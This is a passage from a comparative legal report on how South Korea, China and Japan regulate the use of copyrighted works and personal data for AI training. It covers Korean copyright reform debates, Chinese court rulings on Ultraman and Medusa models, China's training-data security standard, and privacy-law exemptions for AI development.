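The committee mainly argued that fair use is too vague to plan around. Baek said that legal uncertainty was leading developers not to use data at all. This may be true of small companies, but not of Naver, the largest domestic developer. During a parliamentary audit in October 2025, a member of the Assembly disclosed that news made up 13.1% of the data Naver had used for AI development. The uncertainty evidently did not stop Naver from using the data, though it did expose the company to a lawsuit.

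Technology companies have also argued that no new rule is necessary. CCIA (2024), an American technology trade association, told the Korea Copyright Commission that training is already a highly transformative fair use under Korean law. In their letter, the rights holders call complaints about uncertainty "disingenuous" and suggest that developers mainly want to reduce their risk of losing in court. But a company that sincerely expects to win can still want to avoid years of litigation.

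Stephens objects that no exception could give complete certainty, because every exception must pass the three-step test. He is right, but an exception can be useful without giving complete certainty. Japan's Article 30-4 has left little doubt about ordinary pre-training there, even though its proviso remains in dispute. Stephens recommends licensing instead, which works for a broadcaster or a record label but not for millions of anonymous forum posts, the kind of works the new rule would cover under the final plan.

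The music copyright association warned that treating payments as compensation instead of usage fees would weaken creators' bargaining power. Musicians who can only claim money afterwards can't negotiate a price by refusing permission, so they have to accept whatever formula the government sets. From the industry side, Cho Younggi of the Korea Internet Corporations Association doubted at the January meeting that anyone would agree to a government framework for calculating payments, and said that small start-ups would struggle with the procedures.

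The January change made "settle later" harder to carry out, because it now applies mostly to works whose owners are unknown or have no organisation to collect for them, and these are the owners a developer is least able to pay. *생성형 AI와 저작권법* (2025), an article in the Korea Copyright Commission's quarterly journal, finds neither a mining exception nor fair use adequate protection. It instead recommends a wider statutory licence, under which the law grants permission and the developer must pay. It also calls for an exceptional approach to territoriality, so that Korean companies can compete fairly with foreign ones.

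In their letter, the rights holders describe an already flourishing licensing market worth nearly $2.62 billion in 2024. That figure comes from a report on the whole market for AI training datasets, so it probably overstates what developers pay for copyright licences.

Creators' groups complained that they often do not know whether or how developers use their work. Naver's case supports this complaint, since the share of news in its data became public through a parliamentary audit. Critics of the December draft accused the government of favouring secrecy. But the committee was already discussing disclosure as a safeguard that month, and the final plan instructs the culture ministry to include it.

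The committee first offered creators a machine-readable opt-out. The sixteen groups replied that most individual creators lack the technical means to use one, and the final plan calls for an easy-to-use tool. Even an easy tool would solve only part of the problem, because a novelist can mark her own website but not the copies readers have posted elsewhere, and a mark she adds today does not remove her book from datasets developers have already assembled.

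Choi Jiyoung of the Korea Startup Forum warned at the January meeting that Japan was moving fast on AI and that South Korea could lose control of its own industry because of copyright disputes. Neither she nor the other industry representatives quoted that day gave an example of a company that had moved its training abroad. Law professor Choi Sung-jai, by contrast, warned that an exception would let overseas companies profit from Korean content.

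Choi Sung-jai's objection is weaker because copyright law is territorial. A foreign developer that copies Korean works abroad does not need a Korean exception, so refusing to create one does not stop it. An exception would mainly help companies that copy inside South Korea, most of which are Korean. *Were Korean authors' books used to train Claude?* (Hwang, 2026) reports that books by the Nobel laureate Han Kang and by Hwang Sok-yong were on the list of works eligible for payment in the Anthropic settlement. Those authors may receive money under American law for copying that Korean law probably did not reach. In October 2026, a JoongAng Ilbo column complained about large AI companies taking Korean books indiscriminately.

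Two accounts sympathetic to creators also described Japan inaccurately. Asia Business Daily's report on the sixteen groups presented the General Understanding as a move toward tighter regulation, although the document left Article 30-4 unchanged. Stephens wrote that the Japanese exception does not cover users who benefit commercially, but it does.

### What happened to the amendment

The final plan gave the culture ministry until the end of June 2026 to agree a reform with AI companies and creators, and until the end of September to get a bill to the Assembly. It is unclear whether the ministry produced the bill. The Assembly amended the Copyright Act on 10 February 2026, but the amendment deals with piracy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Copyright Act including copyright protection regulation* (2026).

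ZDNet Korea's *AI 학습용 저작물 이용 기준 마련* (2026) reported that the ministry would hold a hearing on standard contracts for AI training on 26 November and publish the contracts by the end of the year, about a quarter later than planned. Copyright reform continued on other subjects. The main topics at a Korea Copyright Commission seminar organised for 20 November were a new right protecting performers from AI imitations and the rules on transmitting works, according to ZDNet Korea's *한국저작권위원회, AI시대 저작권법 개정 논의* (2026).

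A narrower exception could still come through the AI Basic Act, the country's main AI statute. The final plan gave the science ministry until the end of 2026 to draft a rule letting public-interest models train on copyrighted works, either in that Act or in a new one. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the committee decided on 6 November to amend existing laws before writing new ones, so the rule is more likely to go in the Basic Act. 안 (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that a bill from June 2026 would add the principle that developers may use training data that is not personal information. The bill's stated aim is to fill a gap left by privacy law, so it may not affect copyright.

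The government has been making lawful data easier to obtain. Since January 2026 it has labelled some public works as free to use without conditions and others as open only for AI training. It has promised a tax credit for companies that buy training data. An October amendment to the AI Basic Act requires publicly funded projects to share their training data through a national hub, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

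These measures could weaken the fair use defence. Under the fourth factor, a developer that copies without paying is less likely to succeed if the owner could have sold it a licence. If standard contracts and tax credits create a working market for licensing Korean news, books and music, courts will have more reason to treat unlicensed copying as a loss to that market.

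## China's court rulings and data rules for AI training

Unlike Japan, China has no written copyright exception that covers AI training, and unlike South Korea, it has no open-ended defence. Article 24 of its Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission or payment, such as private study and news reporting, and AI training is not among them. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) describes training in China as legally riskier for that reason.

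The list ends with a catch-all for "other circumstances provided by laws and administrative regulations". No law or administrative regulation mentions training, so the catch-all does not cover it unless the legislature or the central government adds a rule that does. Even a listed use must not conflict with the normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the owner. Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026), lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, conclude in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* that training does not fit any item on the list, so it fails before those two conditions are considered.

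In 2011 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, told lower courts that they could find fair use in special cases where innovation and business really needed it. It listed four factors to consider, which closely match the American ones. Some scholars think this imported American fair use into China, while others think it only helps judges decide whether a use fits those listed in the statute. Courts drew on this guidance when a novelist sued Google for scanning her books, but found that copying whole books infringed her rights.

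The Interim Measures on generative AI, which seven government agencies put into force in August 2023, do not settle the matter either. Article 7 requires companies to train on data and models from lawful sources and not to infringe other people's intellectual property. A 2025 commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, interprets this as a duty to get permission or qualify for fair use, but the article does not specify whether training infringes. The agencies also could not have created an exception, because their rules rank below the laws and administrative regulations that the catch-all recognises. Judges therefore had to decide case by case, and the first cases were about cartoon characters.

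### Ultraman in Guangzhou

Ultraman is a Japanese television superhero with a large Chinese following. A company with rights to the character in China sued a website that offered AI chat and image generation. The website paid another company for access to its image model. When users asked for Ultraman, they got pictures very similar to the original.

On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled that the website had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, because its pictures kept the character's original expression and sometimes added new features. Citing the Interim Measures, the judges also found that the website had not taken reasonable care. It had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringing copyright, and did not label its pictures as AI-generated.

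Lawyers disagree about how much that lack of care mattered. In *China GenAI Litigation Update*, Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026) read the ruling as strict liability, with the pictures enough to prove infringement and fault considered only when the judges set damages. Cai and Qiu put more weight on the website's control over what it showed users. On either reading, a company can be directly liable for the output of a model it did not build.

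The court ordered the website to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and to add measures such as keyword filters to stop users from generating the character. It refused to order the deletion of training data. Mondaq's commentary takes the refusal as a sign that judges do not want to interfere with training. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, give a simpler explanation, which is that the website had not trained a model. The judges did not decide whether training was lawful because they had no reason to.

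### Ultraman in Hangzhou

The same rights holder then sued a platform in Hangzhou where users could train their own models with LoRA. This form of fine-tuning takes little compute and produces a small add-on file, leaving the large base model unchanged. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, trained an add-on and published it, and other users made new Ultraman pictures with it.

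The claimant wanted 300,000 yuan, the deletion of all Ultraman material on the platform, and a block on related keywords. According to the law firm CMS, the platform answered that it supplied a neutral tool with many lawful uses, that users had uploaded every picture, and that it removed infringing material when notified.

On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement. The court held that the platform had not infringed directly, because the users had chosen the material and published the results. The judges considered how famous Ultraman was, how obvious the infringement was, how far generative AI could spread it, how the platform made money and what precautions it had taken. They awarded 30,000 yuan and ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and the Ultraman add-ons.

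The court discussed fair use when it considered remedies. The claimant had asked for the deletion of all Ultraman material, including pictures that users had stored but never shared. In refusing, the judges wrote that generative AI generally uses works in training to learn their ideas, style and patterns, keeps them only temporarily, and does not show them to the public. They wrote that training may count as fair use if there is no evidence that its purpose is to use the work's original expression, that it has affected the work's normal use, or that it unreasonably harms the owner.

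CMS calls this the first Chinese judgment to find that training complies with fair use. Ran and colleagues disagree, pointing out that nobody had shown that the platform trained its own base model on Ultraman. They read the mention of fair use as covering only what users might do with stored pictures. The passage that Cai and Qiu quote is broader, since it plainly discusses training by generative AI, but Ran and colleagues are right that the case did not depend on that passage. A court in a later case against a developer could follow it or treat it as an aside.

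The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024 but declined to comment on fair use, because the claimant had appealed only on unfair competition and related points. According to Hogan Lovells, the unfair competition claim failed because the platform's business model was not meant to disrupt competition, and because unfair competition law should not punish again what copyright law has already covered.

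The Hangzhou judges were lenient on training and strict on output because training needs enormous numbers of works, and the owner's loss usually begins when somebody can see or download a copy. Blocking the pictures protects the owner without stopping the model's development. Ma and colleagues add the usual policy arguments, including growth of the industry, the public's interest in new creative work, and the cost of finding and paying millions of owners. They also concede that weakening copyright because licensing is difficult runs against the purpose of copyright law. The reasoning is weakest for works that a model can replace without copying. A novelist can lose readers to AI-written fiction that repeats none of her sentences, and a filter on outputs would not prevent that.

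### Medusa in Shanghai

A user surnamed Li used a platform's LoRA tool to train two models on more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character from the animated series *Fights Break Sphere*. He published and sold the models, and other people used them to make pictures of the character.

On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai held Li liable and cleared the platform. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the judges found copying at every stage, from extracting the pictures to training, publishing and using the models. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result on 29 April 2026, as MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported, but changed the lower court's reasoning about copying.

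The appeal judges reasoned that the reproduction right stops people from fixing a work in a new copy from which somebody can recover it, directly or indirectly. Li's models stored a compressed statistical summary of the pictures, and a model trained this way does not necessarily reproduce them. The judges concluded that training infringed only once a model, on a user's instruction, produced something substantially similar to the original. They ruled against Li because his models had done this.

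The Shanghai judges went further in the developer's favour than the Hangzhou judges, who treated training as a use that fair use might excuse. They reasoned that training may not be copying at all, in which case the developer would need no exception. Their view of the finished model is close to that of the U.S. Copyright Office.

A stored training dataset, such as a folder of screenshots or a server full of novels, is a copy from which anyone can recover the works, so it meets the Shanghai judges' own definition of reproduction. Yet the judges dated the infringement to the model's output. In April 2026, before that judgment was widely known, *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (Ye, Zhao and Lu, 2026) warned that loading, analysing and storing works on a server for training would very likely infringe. The Shanghai ruling casts some doubt on that warning for the training run, but much less for the dataset.

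### What platforms have to do

The Shanghai platform was not held liable, although its users had done much the same thing as those in Hangzhou. It had a reporting button on model pages, reviewed models before publication, and removed the Medusa models promptly after a complaint. The appeal judges also thought that comparing the generated pictures with Medusa took some skill, so ordinary attention would not have revealed the infringement.

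Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, conclude from the three cases that platforms do not normally infringe directly unless they supply the infringing data, control the generation or collude with users. Platforms do not have to check every prompt and upload beforehand. They are liable if they knew or should have known of an infringement and did not act, and a platform that charges users may have to take more care. The Guangzhou ruling does not fit this pattern well, because the website there had not supplied any data or colluded with anyone.

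The Supreme People's Court has since moved toward the Hangzhou approach. On 7 September 2026 it published its first rules on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, known in English as the Opinions. Under Article 3, a claimant must generally prove fault unless another law provides otherwise. For defamation and similar harms to a person, a provider is liable if it receives proper notice and does not promptly stop the output. One of the drafters explained that providers cannot review each result or foresee what users will type (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*).

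The rule for copyright is more flexible. Judges weigh the type of service, who supplied the training data, each party's part in producing the content, the precautions taken and the profits made. A company cannot avoid liability by arguing that a machine made the picture. Developers who release free open-source code and disclose its risks may avoid liability for what others do with it. If courts extend this rule from code to model weights, it could matter to the many Chinese companies that publish their models.

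The rule on evidence may be the most useful part for rights holders. Once they show that a model produced something substantially similar to their work, a developer that denies infringement must provide evidence of its data sources, its training process and how the model operates. Authors in Japan have no comparable way to obtain this evidence. But a Chinese author cannot use the rule to find out whether her novel was in a training set if the model never produces anything substantially similar to it.

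### What the courts have not decided

No reported Chinese judgment decides whether a company may copy millions of works to train a large general model. In all three cases the claimant sued over recognisable pictures of one character, and in Hangzhou and Shanghai users had supplied the training images. Cai and Qiu point out that these judgments cannot show how a court would rule when a developer collects lawful copies itself, trains a model from scratch, and the model's output resembles no particular work.

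If the Seoul novelist sued over the copy of her book on a server in Beijing, the developer would cite the Hangzhou passage, since a general chatbot learns from her book along with millions of others and is not designed to reproduce it. The developer would also cite the Shanghai judgment to argue that training is not copying until the model outputs the book. The novelist would cite the closed list of exceptions in Article 24 and the copy on the server. Her case would be much stronger if the developer took the book from a pirate site, because Cai and Qiu regard training on unlawfully obtained works as infringement, and Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires lawful sources.

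The judge in her case would be free to disagree with all three courts, because precedent is not binding in China. Ran and colleagues describe earlier judgments as having only informational value. The Opinions carry more practical weight, but they are a policy document. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they guide courts in applying existing law and do not create new law.

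The Opinions set no rule on unlicensed training or on copyright in AI outputs. Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, told reporters that this was because the drafters disagreed sharply over both issues, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026). The drafters had consulted lower courts, government departments, industry and scholars. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship* (2026), a post on a blog about the court, explains that the drafters chose a policy document partly because formal judicial interpretations take longer and are meant to last.

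The court did revise one of those interpretations, on copyright disputes, effective 1 September 2026. The revision refined the rules on fair use, but the change highlighted in Lexis China's *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* (2026) concerns photographs and drawings of art in public places.

### Does training fail the fair use test?

In July 2026 Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued that most AI training in China does not meet the legal standard for fair use. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* (2026) presents this as a direct challenge to the fair-use defense that Chinese developers increasingly use. Hu is also deputy director of a research centre under the National Copyright Administration, so his view may carry some weight with copyright officials.

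The drafters of the Opinions published the main arguments for and against a general exemption for training, which An Ranran (2026) summarises in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. Opponents argued that a model can sometimes reproduce its training data or produce work that competes with it. They also argued that training varies too much, for instance in whether it is commercial, for one rule to fit every case, and that the statute and its regulations do not allow training to count as fair use.

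Supporters replied that training resembles human learning, does not interfere with the normal use of a work, and usually does not reproduce it. They added that owners are too numerous and scattered for developers to realistically ask each one for permission.

The high licensing costs that supporters cite are a good reason for the legislature to add training to the statute's list, but they do not show that training is already on it. Ran and colleagues describe two theories meant to avoid this problem, under which training falls outside copyright altogether.

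One theory is that a model breaks text into fragments and analyses them as samples of language, so it never uses the expression that copyright protects. Japan's Article 30-4 rests on a similar idea, but there the legislature adopted it. The theory fits most of what a general model does with a novel, but not the passages the model memorises.

The other theory is that Chinese law protects only against stable copies, and training makes none if works pass through memory and then disappear. This may be right about the training run, but developers normally download and keep their datasets first, and the theory's supporters accept that permanent storage probably counts as reproduction.

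Several scholars want to replace an all-or-nothing rule for training. Li An's *机器学习的版权规则* proposes a graded scheme. Training that makes no use of a work's expression would be freely allowed. Training on the common expression of many authors would be fair use, but owners could opt out. Imitating one particular author without permission would infringe. Under this scheme, the Ultraman and Medusa add-ons would infringe, while most pre-training would be allowed.

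Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin (*從技術本位到利益平衡*, 2025) object to deciding the question from the technology alone. They would consider what the company ultimately uses the model for and whether its safeguards reduce the risk to the market for the original works. Ma Yide and Wang Ting (*人工智能训练数据版权侵权风险规制*, 2025) find the current fair use clause poorly suited to AI and want a proper fair use system with real transparency duties. Li An also wants developers to disclose the copyright information of their training data. Without this disclosure, authors would find it hard to enforce an opt-out.

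### The security standard for training data

Chinese standards bodies have already written detailed rules on what a training set may contain, while courts and scholars argue about copyright. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the technical document *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003). A national standard built on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, alongside a companion standard on handling data for pre-training and fine-tuning.

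The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. The standard still matters in practice because a company launching a public chatbot in China generally has to assess the chatbot's security and file with the internet regulator, and the standard sets out what the assessment should cover.

The 2024 document has the developer check the data several times:

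| When | What the developer checks | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | The content of that source | No collection if more than 5% is illegal or harmful |
| After collecting from it | The data actually gathered | No training on it if more than 5% is illegal or harmful |
| Before training, by hand | At least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole dataset | At least 96% must pass |
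| Before training, by software | At least 10% of the whole dataset, using keywords and classifiers | At least 98% must pass |

"Illegal or harmful" refers to twenty kinds of content listed in China's rules for online information, including incitement to subvert the state, rumours that disturb public order, pornography and sensational headlines. In the two checks before training, an item fails if it presents any of 31 listed risks, including political content, discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of individuals' rights.

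The hand check allows at most 160 failures in 4,000 items, or 4%. The accuracy of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the collection, even for a dataset of hundreds of millions of documents. If 4.5% of the dataset were bad, a sample of 4,000 would pass only about one time in fifteen. Because both limits are percentages, a dataset of a billion documents could contain nearly 20 million bad ones and still pass the stricter 98% limit. For that reason the document also calls for developers to filter the entire dataset, and the samples test whether the filtering worked.

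The document also covers data sources. Developers should keep the licence for open-source data, the contract for data they buy, and records of data they collect themselves. They should not collect pages whose owners have refused, for example through robots.txt. They need a plan for managing intellectual property, and should not train on material they have found to contain an infringement.

### Free to copy, limited in what to keep

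Copyright law and the security standard can therefore conflict over whether a developer may use a given file. For example, a developer in Beijing might want to copy two websites. One publishes novels and blocks crawlers in its robots.txt file. The other is an overseas forum that allows crawling, but 8% of its posts criticise the Chinese government in ways the rules classify as illegal.

Under the Hangzhou reasoning, a court might excuse copying both sites to train a general chatbot. Under the standard, the developer should collect neither. It should exclude the novels because the owner has refused, although neither Article 24 nor the three judgments give authors a general opt-out. It should exclude the whole forum because 8% of the content is harmful, which exceeds the 5% limit. The harmless 92% is lost too, even if every author on the forum would have agreed to the training.

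The standard protects authors less reliably than this example suggests. Infringement of intellectual property is one of the 31 risks, so in principle an infringing item fails the test. But a reviewer reading an excerpt from a novel can recognise banned content far more easily than a missing licence, so a pirated novel with no objectionable passages could easily pass. The Supreme People's Court also left open whether unlicensed training infringes at all.

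Different people also enforce the two sets of rules. A rights holder has to discover the copying, sue and usually point to a similar output, perhaps years later, while the regulator can ask about the data before the product launches. A developer that is not very worried about lawsuits may still spend heavily on filtering, because failing the assessment can delay the launch.

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the company trained the model. An American company that trains in Tokyo and wants to offer its chatbot in Shanghai would have to meet the Chinese data rules, even though Japanese law permitted the copying. A company that trains in Beijing and offers its model only to customers abroad falls outside the Measures, but Chinese copyright law still applies to the copies on its servers in China.

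## Personal data as training material in the three countries

Suppose the Seoul novelist writes a memoir that describes her neighbour's cancer treatment. She owns the copyright and can license the book to an AI developer, but she cannot consent on her neighbour's behalf, because privacy law protects the people a text describes. Article 30-4 lets a developer in Japan copy the memoir without asking the author, but it does not settle whether the developer may collect the neighbour's diagnosis.

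Other training material raises the same problem. Web pages name people and mention their illnesses and convictions. Chat logs contain things that users may have told nobody else. Medical records have little or no copyright protection, but privacy law protects them strictly. Moving servers abroad also helps a developer less with privacy law than with copyright law, because privacy laws often apply based on where the people in the data are. Japan's law covers foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan while offering them goods or services, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026).

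### Japan's exemption for statistics and AI

Under Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information, a company can usually collect and use personal data without consent if it specifies its purpose and tells people what it is. Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, contrasts this with EU law, under which a company generally needs a legal ground for any processing. The Japanese act requires consent to acquire sensitive information such as medical history, creed or a criminal record, and to give personal data to another company, send it abroad or use it for a new purpose.

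The rules on sensitive information and sharing caused AI developers the most trouble. A crawler that gathers millions of pages inevitably collects information about some people's illnesses and convictions, and no company could ask all of them for consent. Katsuya Uga, an administrative law scholar, says in *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (BUSINESS LAWYERS, 2026) that the most conscientious companies hesitated the most.

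On 10 July 2026 the Diet enacted a revision that lifts both consent requirements for "statistical creation". The term covers analysis that draws general trends or characteristics from large amounts of data, leaves out information about individuals, and poses little risk to them. It can include AI training. Companies get two new options:

- They may collect sensitive information that is already public, for instance by scraping websites.
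- They may give personal data to another company, including sensitive data, even if they originally collected it for a different purpose.

The conditions appear in a draft paper of 1 October 2026 from the secretariat of the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator. A company must publish its name and what it intends to build, use the data for nothing else, guard against anyone restoring the original data, and delete data it no longer needs. Companies that share data need a written agreement, and the recipient may not pass the data on. The supplier must remove high-risk details that the project does not need, unless doing so is technically difficult. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the secretariat wants each sharing deal listed on a public page that search engines can read, with both companies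 named.

Under these rules, a hospital would not need patients' consent to give a developer their records, with names attached, to train a model that predicts complications. But doctors have a duty of confidentiality, and the upper house asked the government to clarify how the exemption fits with that duty and with the ethical guidelines for medical research.

It is less clear whether training a general chatbot counts as statistical creation. The secretariat says the exemption covers models that keep no link to a particular person, but a chatbot that has memorised someone's address has kept such a link. The commission has yet to issue the rules that will specify which kinds of AI development qualify.

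The two houses of the Diet gave the commission different advice on this. In May a lower house committee asked the government not to interpret "statistical creation" so narrowly that it shrinks the exemption. In a July resolution, an upper house committee asked only for a proper interpretation, and told the government to consider the risk that a model identifies people or infers sensitive facts about them.

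**Penalties.** The revision lets the commission impose a financial penalty, called a surcharge, for the first time. It can do so only if all of these conditions hold:

- The company broke one of the listed rules, which include those on the new exemption.
- It received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
- It did not take reasonable care.
- The harm is significant.
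- The violation affected more than 1,000 people.

The surcharge equals what the company received, so at worst the company loses its gain. A developer that puts improperly obtained data into its own model, without selling the data, may have received nothing for the commission to take. Uga would have preferred a stronger penalty, pointing out that the EU and China can base fines on turnover and that companies worry about the maximum even when regulators rarely impose it. The surcharge also does not cover leaks caused by neglected security. The government dropped a plan for lawsuits by consumer groups after businesses objected, leaving enforcement largely to the commission, which has about 240 staff.

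Tougher criminal penalties and a new offence of improperly acquiring personal data take effect on 17 January 2027. The exemption and the surcharge start on a date the Cabinet has yet to set, no later than 17 July 2028, and the current consent rules apply until then.

Lawmakers in the Diet argued most over letting companies obtain medical histories with names and addresses attached, according to 渡邉 (2026), in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo19 令和8年改正法案 国会審議状況*. Some opposition parties wanted to exclude sensitive data altogether. The Communist newspaper しんぶん赤旗 reported that expert witnesses raised objections at an upper house hearing on 19 June. The Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists voted against the bill, arguing that it could still disadvantage the public, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

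The commission replied that statistics with no link to particular people are unlikely to harm anyone. After the vote, it also promised detailed rules on governance, disclosure and security (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan's PPC prepares strict implementation rules after privacy law overhaul*). Its reply is convincing for the finished statistics, but the critics were worried about the identifiable records that companies would share before producing them. The written agreements and the ban on passing data on address that worry, if a small regulator can enforce them.

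### South Korea's approval system

South Korean law normally requires a company to have separate consent, or another legal basis, before it uses personal data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Developers can use pseudonymised data, in which they have removed or replaced whatever directly identifies a person. This works for a table of purchases, but blurring every face in a street video can remove what a delivery robot needs to learn, such as where a pedestrian is looking. Some companies got temporary permission to use original recordings through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends certain rules for a trial.

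South Korea's National Assembly passed a permanent version on 20 August 2026, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026). The commission (PIPC) has the same English name as Japan's regulator. The government promulgated the law on 8 September, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* (2026). Companies will then be able to use lawfully collected personal data in its original form, without new consent, to develop or improve AI.

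They must meet three conditions, which the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee sets out in BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026):

1. Developing the AI with anonymised or pseudonymised data would be difficult.
2. The company processes the data in a secure environment or takes equivalent precautions.
3. The purpose includes a public or social benefit, or protecting the interests of the people concerned or of others, and the risk of unfair harm is clearly low.

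Under the text that BKL describes, the exemption requires both a need for original data and a public interest. PIPC's English press release joins the two conditions with "or", which would make the exemption much wider.

PIPC decides each application and can attach conditions. It also decides which other privacy rules to lift for the project, including those on sensitive information and on processing abroad. Riskier projects need a risk assessment first, and PIPC publishes a summary of it along with the applicant's name. If an approved company has not started within six months and has no good reason, PIPC must stop the processing. A draft decree of 23 November would also require companies to appoint a responsible person and delete the data once they no longer need it, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026).

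Unlike Japan's exemption, the Korean one covers only data the company already holds, so it creates no new right to scrape websites or obtain another company's records. For personal data on public web pages, PIPC's 2024 guide lets developers rely on their legitimate interests, provided these clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned.

Penalties in South Korea are much heavier. In February 2026, after a series of large data leaks, the National Assembly raised the maximum fine for serious or repeated violations to 10% of revenue, according to Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*.

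In *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, Min (2026) objects that the amendment gives the regulator a decision that data protection law normally leaves to accountable companies working within enforceable limits. PIPC would both approve a project and supervise it, and Min asks who would supervise PIPC. In *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, the patent attorney 권 (2026) uses the sandbox to illustrate a related problem. In May 2026 the science ministry allowed an AI system for severe trauma care to record the resuscitation room without asking patients first, because many arrive unconscious. The developer has to seek consent afterwards and remove identifying details. The public benefit was obvious, as it was for the delivery robots and a detector of phone scams, but the patients, pedestrians and callers had not applied to take part in an experiment.

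PIPC argues that the permission belonged in the general privacy law because the sandbox rested on laws for promoting industry, which did not protect privacy well enough. Its chair, Song Kyung-hee, called the amendment a reasonable framework at a time when AI development determines national competitiveness. According to Asia Business Daily, one of the bill's sponsors told a committee that he wanted to remove barriers to "sovereign AI", meaning AI the country builds for itself. Publishing the approvals partly answers Min, because outsiders can see what PIPC has allowed. It does less for the people 권 describes, since they may learn of a decision only after PIPC has made it.

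### China's consent rules and data leaving the country

China has no comparable exemption. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows a company to process personal data only on one of the grounds listed in Article 13. The main one is consent, which a company must obtain again if its purpose changes. Others include carrying out a contract with the person. The list has no general ground for a company's legitimate interests, so a Chinese developer cannot rely on them to train on public web pages, as PIPC allows.

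China's Personal Information Protection Law lets companies process information that people have made public, within a "reasonable scope", unless the person has refused. If the use would greatly affect someone's rights, the company needs their consent. The law does not define reasonable scope, so a developer scraping a forum has to judge whether training falls within it. Sensitive information, which includes health and financial data and anything about children under 14, requires separate consent, meaning a specific agreement rather than a clause in long terms of service. The Interim Measures on generative AI repeat the consent requirement for training data. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

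A developer that collects data in China and trains elsewhere also has to get the data out of the country. It has to tell people who will receive their data abroad and why, and normally has to get separate consent. Beyond that, the rules depend on how many people's data it sends out in a calendar year. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, set the current thresholds in March 2024:

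| Personal data sent abroad since 1 January | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | No special procedure |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification |
| Sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification |
| More than 1 million people, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | A security assessment by the regulator |

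Operators of critical infrastructure need the assessment to export any amount of personal data, and anyone exporting "important data" needs it too. Important data is information that could endanger national security or the economy. Letting engineers in Tokyo read logs stored in Beijing counts as exporting the data.

A chatbot operator will reach the strictest level quickly because some users will disclose health information. An operator with 50,000 Chinese users would appear to need no special procedure, but it needs a security assessment if 10,000 of them have mentioned their health. Before the thresholds were relaxed in 2024, a company needed an assessment once it had exported data on 100,000 people, and foreign business groups complained about the burden.

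A company that collects personal data abroad, processes it in China and sends it out again is exempt from China's data-export procedures, as long as it adds no personal data from China and no important data. Sending the data to China may still break the law of the country where the company collected it. In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC, found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China without consent.

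A developer can avoid China's procedures for exporting personal data by training there and exporting only the finished model, though separate export controls on AI technology may apply. If the model has memorised people's details, the regulator could argue that exporting it also exports personal data. The 2024 rules do not cover that case.

### Training on users' conversations

A chatbot operator might have two million users in each country and want to train its next model on their conversations. Copyright is a minor obstacle, since the terms of service can license whatever users type. But the conversations also contain personal data, such as one user's account of her own depression and her brother's arrest.

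In Japan, the operator can train on the conversations without asking her if it told users from the start that it would. Under the commission's guidelines, she in effect agreed to the operator having her diagnosis by typing it in. Her brother has not agreed to the operator having information about his arrest, and the new exemption for collecting sensitive information does not seem to cover it, because the exemption applies only to information that is already public, and a private chat is not. Until the sharing exemption takes effect, the operator needs users' consent to give the logs to another company for training.

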